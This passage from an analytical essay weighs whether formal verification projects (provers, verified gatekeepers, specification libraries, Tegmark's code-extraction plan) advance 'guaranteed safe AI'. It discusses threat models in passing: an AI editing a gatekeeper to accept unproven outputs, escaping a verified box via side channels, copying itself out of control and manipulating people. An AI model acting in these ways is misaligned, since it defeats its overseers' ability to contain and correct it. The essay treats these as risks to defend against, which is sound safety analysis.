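| Time | Fewer easy targets for an AI attacker | People who use the time to build the guarantee |

### Provers and the work they leave over

A prover is easy to use on a new subject, because it applies the same rules of inference whether a statement is about sorted lists or drug doses. The infrastructure that Ammann wants to build around provers would also suit different subjects, such as firewalls and power grids. Her plan includes a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof and lets many AI agents work in parallel on their own copies.

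Skill at finding proofs may transfer less easily. The early 2026 issue of Dougherty's newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, describes VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 proof tasks from 23 real software projects. The benchmark was a response to the worry that the quirks of Lean's mathematics library have too much influence on people's beliefs about AI's ability in Lean. Transferring that ability from software to epidemics would be a bigger concern than transferring it from mathematics to software within one language.

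The benefit of automating proofs also depends on how much of the total work is proving. Proving seL4 correct took much longer than designing and writing it, so an AI that did the proofs would have saved most of the effort. Suppose instead that a guarantee for general AI needs 1,000 person-years, 200 for proofs and 800 for the world model and specification. Automating all the proofs would still leave 800 person-years of work. These figures are invented, but Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that many of the greatest challenges are in modelling and specification.

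The main argument against the stepping-stone claim is that software proofs give engineers very little practice in modelling anything outside a computer. A team that had verified 100 firewalls for waterworks would have proofs about messages, but no model of water chemistry or of the staff who read the messages.

AI could also help write specifications, but it can't yet do so reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, finds that systems for translating ordinary language into logic usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so proofs based on their translations can give false assurance.

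### A base for the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a program, so an AI that can write to its memory can change "reject" to "accept" without proving anything. Verified kernels, compilers and processors would prevent this kind of attack, and any gatekeeper for general AI would need them or something equally secure. Of the five contributions, this one is the most directly connected to the larger goal.

Part of such a base already exists. Dougherty describes muInference, a minimal system that runs AI models on an ordinary processor inside seL4. He used it as a sealed compartment in a network simulation and found it so closed that it didn't even have a text terminal another program could read. Frontier models run on large clusters of specialised chips, so a verified base for them would be much harder to build.

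Dougherty thinks that a superintelligent AI could probably escape a verified box through a side channel. He is betting that AI will become far better than people at finding proofs before it becomes that dangerous. If he is right, there will be a period when such boxes are practical to build and strong enough to be useful.

However secure its base, a gatekeeper is still only as good as its specification.

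### Specifications and models that others can reuse

Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 list of projects included a library of safety specifications, with tools for combining them and adapting them to new uses. They also wanted formal versions of mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering, grounded in physics. Another project would translate between formal languages, so that a programmer working in Dafny could use theorems mathematicians had proved in Lean.

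How widely people can reuse an entry depends on what it describes. A formal description of a RISC-V processor is the same in a hospital and a power station. A model of water flow works in any town once an engineer enters the lengths and diameters of the pipes. But a rule that a valve must shut at 90 litres is useless for a tank of a different size, as is one company's staff access policy for another company.

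Even within software, a library may cover less than its builders hope. Dougherty likes CSLib, an effort to build a shared Lean library for computer science, but isn't sure how much real-world software draws on the contents of an undergraduate course. In an earlier issue, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), he identified a separate obstacle, which he calls the elicitation and validation problem. Somebody has to get specifications from the people who know what they want, and then check them. He considered this a very important part of the plan and asked whether anyone was working on it.

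Verified controllers contribute more to this part of the larger goal than verified software does. Work on cars, aircraft and antibiotics produces models of braking, flight and the human body, and engineers can check the assumptions in these models against measurements. The models are far from a model of society, but building them gives people practice in modelling, the skill the larger goal requires most. ARIA's cancelled second round of physical applications would have provided more of that practice than its cybersecurity projects can.

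### What a demonstration can prove to a sceptic

Ammann hopes for what she calls "discursive impact". If real organisations use systems with quantitative guarantees, engineers, standards bodies and AI safety researchers may change their minds about what is achievable, and attempt more.

DARPA's HACMS programme is a good precedent. When Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall in 2025, he cited HACMS as proof that verified software could be made secure in practice, and the programme's former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. The demonstration was still influencing a funder about a decade later, but it encouraged that funder to pay for more of the verified software it had demonstrated. It provided no evidence about models of supply chains or people.

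A verified firewall would also do little to settle the dispute with critics, because many of them already accept that verification works for software. Hatfield-Dodds, who is one of them, commented on Ammann's essay that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet, which is about a mechanical lock. To change his mind, a demonstration would have to rest on a model of something other than a computer.

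Goldhaber and Omohundro also observed that societies tend to act on a threat only after it has caused harm, and then demand prevention quickly. They therefore suggested building small "demo networks", such as a provably secure camera system, that others could adopt after an AI-powered attack. A finished design would be valuable then, but after an attack on a power grid the public would probably demand a secure grid, and a guarantee for general AI might be no closer.

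### Making society harder to attack

Goldhaber and Omohundro also argue that each piece of provably secure infrastructure leaves less for a malicious user or a rogue AI to disrupt. Dougherty likewise argues that an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control would find it harder to take over if engineers had hardened the power grid. He recalls a researcher who told him, "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot", and asked him to make sure SSH wasn't broken.

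*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter encouraging applications to ARIA's cybersecurity call, compares the task to Y2K preparations, in which organisations had to repair date-handling code before a fixed deadline. The letter cites reports that Anthropic's latest models have found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed since 2003.

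Defenders can use such models too. Dougherty mentions that the company AISLE found 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, apparently without formal methods. Ammann argues for proof because a tool for finding bugs is just as useful to an attacker. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender repairs 95. An attacker needs only one of the other five, and the defender can't tell whether any are left. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

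People can search existing code for bugs today, while a proof needs a specification and often requires rewriting the code. If time is short, patching may protect more systems. Proof is better for the few components that everything else relies on, where a single remaining flaw would do great harm.

Time gained in this way helps every approach to AI safety, including those that don't use proofs, but it brings an end-to-end guarantee closer only if people use it to work on the missing parts. Omohundro made a similar point about a pause in AI development. He said he would welcome a pause if it were possible, but that it would have long-term value only if humanity used the extra time. He wanted people to use it to develop the pieces of provable safety.

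### Omohundro's first stage and Dai's objection

Omohundro made that remark in August 2024 in an online exchange with Wei Dai, who had worked in cryptography. Dai asked whether Omohundro expected to formalise social systems and the properties people want them to have. Dai doubted that philosophers understood human values well enough, or would in time.

Dai quoted an example from one of his older essays, in which a property owner lives in an impregnable fortress, but an AI uses a convincing but wrong argument to persuade them to give up their goals. It is unclear whether the owner's property is still secure. Dai saw no way to define "secure" here without referring to the owner's goals, which nobody has formally defined.

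Omohundro replied that the immediate problem was the weakness of basic systems such as voting, banking and communication. For the longer term, he suggested formalising mechanisms for collective decisions, including quadratic voting. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on a question costs *n*² credits, so three votes cost nine. A proof could show that the software charges the right amount, counts each vote once and reports the correct total.

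Dai welcomed the lower ambition as more feasible but said that it didn't address many dangers, including bioweapons made with AI. He couldn't see how such work could be an alternative to pausing AI. The proof about the voting software would remain valid even if someone used AI to design a biological virus, or if an AI had manipulated every voter, which was the kind of danger in Dai's fortress example.

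Omohundro answered that any low ambition was "just for this initial stage", and that more advanced solutions couldn't exist without that stage. People can't fully trust a social contract to be carried out as written unless it runs on correct software and unbreakable hardware. He hoped later stages would allow absolute limits on the world's total computing power, the agency of AI systems and uncontrolled self-improvement.

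He is right about the order, because an agreement that relies on chips to limit computing power is worthless if one party can secretly reprogram its chips. But this only makes the first stage necessary for some later solutions, and Dai objected that it isn't sufficient. Secure hardware doesn't prevent bioweapons by itself. Omohundro's later proposal of an approved list for DNA synthesisers would provide part of what is missing, but only to the extent that the experts who write the list can recognise a dangerous sequence.

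Dai also asked whether any experts in formal methods thought people could soon define the classes of AI attack and the properties that defences should have. In his experience, cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. This is a serious difficulty for the later stages, and Omohundro's example of voting machines adds to it. He noted that hackers were still finding vulnerabilities in the machines after decades of work, and a voting machine's job is far simpler than regulating what AI may do.

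### Many applications from one workflow

Ammann's essay describes another route to broad coverage. Each application of guaranteed safe AI may be narrow, but she argues that the workflow for producing them can be general. The same people and tools could make a controller for a power grid one month and a planner for a vaccine supply chain the next. No single guarantee would cover everything AI does, but users might find a verified application for most of what they need.

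The claim is plausible for domains that scientists understand well, and Ammann thinks there are more of these than people might expect. The difficulty is with other tasks, such as negotiating a contract, comforting a patient or planning a political campaign. Someone who wants AI for these can do without it, wait for a specification that may never come, or use an AI without a guarantee. If most people choose the last option, the dangerous system is still in use.

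Suppose the workflow covers 90 per cent of the tasks people want AI to do. If every task were equally risky, accidents might fall by about 90 per cent. But a general AI that tries to escape or gain power needs only one opportunity, which it could find in the other 10 per cent. Those tasks may also be riskier than average, because they include open-ended conversation, where an AI could manipulate people.

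*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) argues that any fixed set of rules leaves out some safe programs, so complete coverage is impossible.

Research on AI agents also suggests that blocking bad actions isn't enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of transactional agents in which intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe completion of the task. The survey calls this the "verifier tax". For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight before the gatekeeper blocks the replacement booking. The customer is then left without a flight, even though every action that took effect passed its check.

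According to the same survey, runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover just one step or a short period. None of the approaches it reviewed was at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

### Feasible in one domain, important in another

Hatfield-Dodds complained that when advocates discuss feasibility, they describe guaranteed safe AI as suited to closed, well-understood domains, but when they argue for its importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He added that the two arguments often come from different people.

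One advocate may consistently believe that verified valve controllers are feasible, and another that a guarantee for general AI is important. The mistake is to combine these beliefs and conclude that advocates are proposing something both feasible and as important as that guarantee.

Ammann partly avoids the mistake, because she argues that narrow applications, such as protecting power grids and water supplies, matter for reasons that don't depend on an end-to-end guarantee. But she also presents the approach as a concrete engineering solution for AI systems that are no longer safe to interact with directly. That use requires every output of the AI to pass through a gatekeeper, so nobody may use the AI for anything outside the closed domains. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint is fair against any argument for such containment that leaves out this restriction.

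A reader can test a claim that narrow work leads to the larger goal by replacing the general term with a particular guarantee. For example, it is credible that a verified firewall would prevent strangers from sending commands to a pumping station, but not that it would make general AI controllable.

### Is software security AI safety?

One commenter told Hatfield-Dodds that Ammann's proposals for securing cyberspace were worth saving even if the rest failed. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, and that AI might change the economics enough to make it happen, but said "it's not really an AI safety agenda". He later clarified that it could be part of one.

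Replies connected the narrow work to the larger goal in several ways. One commenter said secure software would help with AI control, the practice of using AI systems under safeguards that should work even if the systems are hostile. Another imagined a developer with a well-behaved AI powerful enough to help slow a dangerous race. A hostile state that stole a copy could use it to defeat the plan, and this commenter thought no leading company was close to being able to stop a determined state from stealing its models.

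The case for verification is strong for software that stores, runs and confines AI models, but weaker for a shop's payment system, where verification would mostly prevent ordinary crime. The disagreement shrinks once people say which software they mean.

Dougherty grants that hardened infrastructure is a public good whatever one thinks about AI, but says that superintelligence could justify much more of it. Suppose that hardening a control system costs £10 million and would prevent £4 million of losses from ordinary attacks. Those savings alone don't justify the work. But if there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI attack that would cause £10 billion of damage, and hardening would prevent it, the expected benefit rises to £14 million, which is more than the cost. People worried about AI should therefore want some projects that ordinary security risks wouldn't justify.

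### What companies would pay for anyway

Businesses may soon pay for much of the narrow work. Willison (2025), in *9th December 2025*, passed on a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, because AI-written code benefits from stronger checks and AI makes the difficult verification tools easier to use. Galois, a company that works on verification, makes a similar case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. Investors are interested too. Dougherty reported in late 2025 that Harmonic, which makes the AI prover Aristotle, had raised 120 million dollars.

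*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and claims that, at the speed AI works, machine verification is worth the effort and essential to productivity. Its evidence is the experience of one specialist in formal methods, and the paper doesn't claim that others would get the same result.

If companies will fund better provers anyway, public money for provers achieves less than it appears to. But companies choose the targets that their customers pay for. In the newsletter issue *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty warned that investment in formal methods doesn't improve AI security by default. In early 2026 he asked whether advances in verified programming would reach AI security, and told readers to assume they wouldn't so that somebody would try to prove him wrong. One start-up he examined seemed to have mostly cryptocurrency clients.

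This suggests that funders who care about AI safety should leave general proof tools to the market and support work that companies are unlikely to fund, such as secure containers for AI models, better methods for eliciting specifications, and world models for domains with no obvious customer. Those world models are also what an end-to-end guarantee most lacks.

Better provers may also make AI more capable in general. Dalrymple called it a "win-win" for AI companies to train their models with ARIA's free tools, since the improved models would make the tools more valuable. But a model that reasons better about proofs may also get better at tasks nobody wants it to do. This concern led Dougherty to withhold some ideas about combining structured program search with large-scale training. He wasn't convinced that such methods would mostly help defenders, and he didn't think society was ready for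 them.

Ammann doesn't expect AI that can use formal methods to cause a sudden leap in capability, because its skills are similar to those of today's models. This is a reasonable answer to fears of a sudden leap, but it doesn't address a steady acceleration. The commercial argument partly eases this concern. If companies would build the provers anyway, a public programme adds little to either the danger or the benefit.

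### Tegmark's alternative

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark proposed a way to get the benefits of powerful AI without having to guarantee that a deployed general AI is safe. Developers would use their strongest neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, extract these into ordinary code with proofs, and deploy only the code. Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

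On this plan, the narrow work would be the main route to safety, and society would rely on a growing collection of verified tools. The plan depends on how much of a network's knowledge people can extract. Tegmark pointed out that cats can't write code, while humans can express a modest fraction of what they know in languages such as Python. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, and that networks close to superintelligence would therefore be very good at converting their knowledge into code.

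Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of useful knowledge left in the network could grow. Suppose developers can extract 30 per cent of one network's 100 units of useful knowledge, which leaves 70. From a later network with 1,000 units, they can extract 60 per cent, which leaves 400. The share they can extract has doubled, but they now gain far more by deploying the network itself.

Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't match machine learning at every task, and the difficulty of specifying some tasks strengthens this objection. Rocket guidance suits Tegmark's plan because engineers can state where the rocket should go and how much fuel it may burn. Face recognition suits the plan much less, because people recognise faces easily but can't write down how, and a verified program would also need a specification of whose face is whose. A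 company that deployed its neural network for such tasks would have an advantage over one that waited for verified code.

Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, that a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent, doesn't apply to most extracted programs. A verified rocket controller run in a loop still only controls a rocket. The danger would come from a program that accepts any goal and returns a plan. A proof that it always finds the most effective plan would make it more dangerous if someone misused it.

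The network kept in the laboratory can still give advice on any subject, so the loop remains possible for anyone who can query it. Tegmark's plan therefore needs strict limits on who may query the network and what they may ask, and enough security to prevent theft. Developers could require every answer to be a program with a proof, but someone would still have to decide which specifications are acceptable. A request for the most persuasive possible political message might be precisely specified and still be one the laboratory should refuse.

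Under the plan, companies would also have to give up their most profitable use of their best models, so it depends on cooperation, as ARIA's original plan did. Tegmark said that controllable tools could deliver much of what people hope for from AI, such as cures for cancer, if developers took the time to work out how.

### One layer among several

Dougherty relies on layers of defence rather than a complete solution. In the "Swiss cheese" picture of safety he uses, every layer has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. He says a proof can make one software module solid, but the whole system still has holes because the specification may not match the world and attackers may use side channels.

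Verifying components can leave large gaps in security. ARIA estimates that even if all code were perfect, at least 60 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks would remain, and probably more because attackers would switch to other methods.

On this view, narrow work is justified even with no prospect of an end-to-end guarantee. In an earlier post, *A brief case for theorems*, Dougherty saw value in theorems even though he gave "a deeply slim chance" to a strategy that depends on AI deployments perfectly meeting specifications that everyone agrees are right.

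The layered view fits badly with the name "guaranteed safe AI". In the comments on Ammann's essay, someone who worked on the approach called the name a misnomer if people accept that the approach provides only some of the layers, because a guarantee doesn't bring Swiss cheese to mind. Another commenter understood Ammann to mean that the approach itself isn't Swiss cheese, even if it belongs in a wider portfolio that is. Dougherty dropped the name from his newsletter at the end of 2025, giving the same reason as the first commenter. He added that he saw more value in relatively easy and uncontroversial work that wouldn't happen by default than in the original, "very scifi" programme.

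The 2024 paper defines its guarantee relative to a world model and a specification. The short name leaves out both conditions, and a minister or company director who hears only the name could easily conclude that the AI can't do harm. The word "guaranteed" is accurate when the speaker says what the guarantee covers, as the seL4 team does in its published list of assumptions.

The commenter who called the name a misnomer still defended the method. If engineers prove each module and each connection between modules correct, any remaining error must be in the world model or the specification. This holds only for what the proofs cover, but engineers can use it to see where they need other protection.
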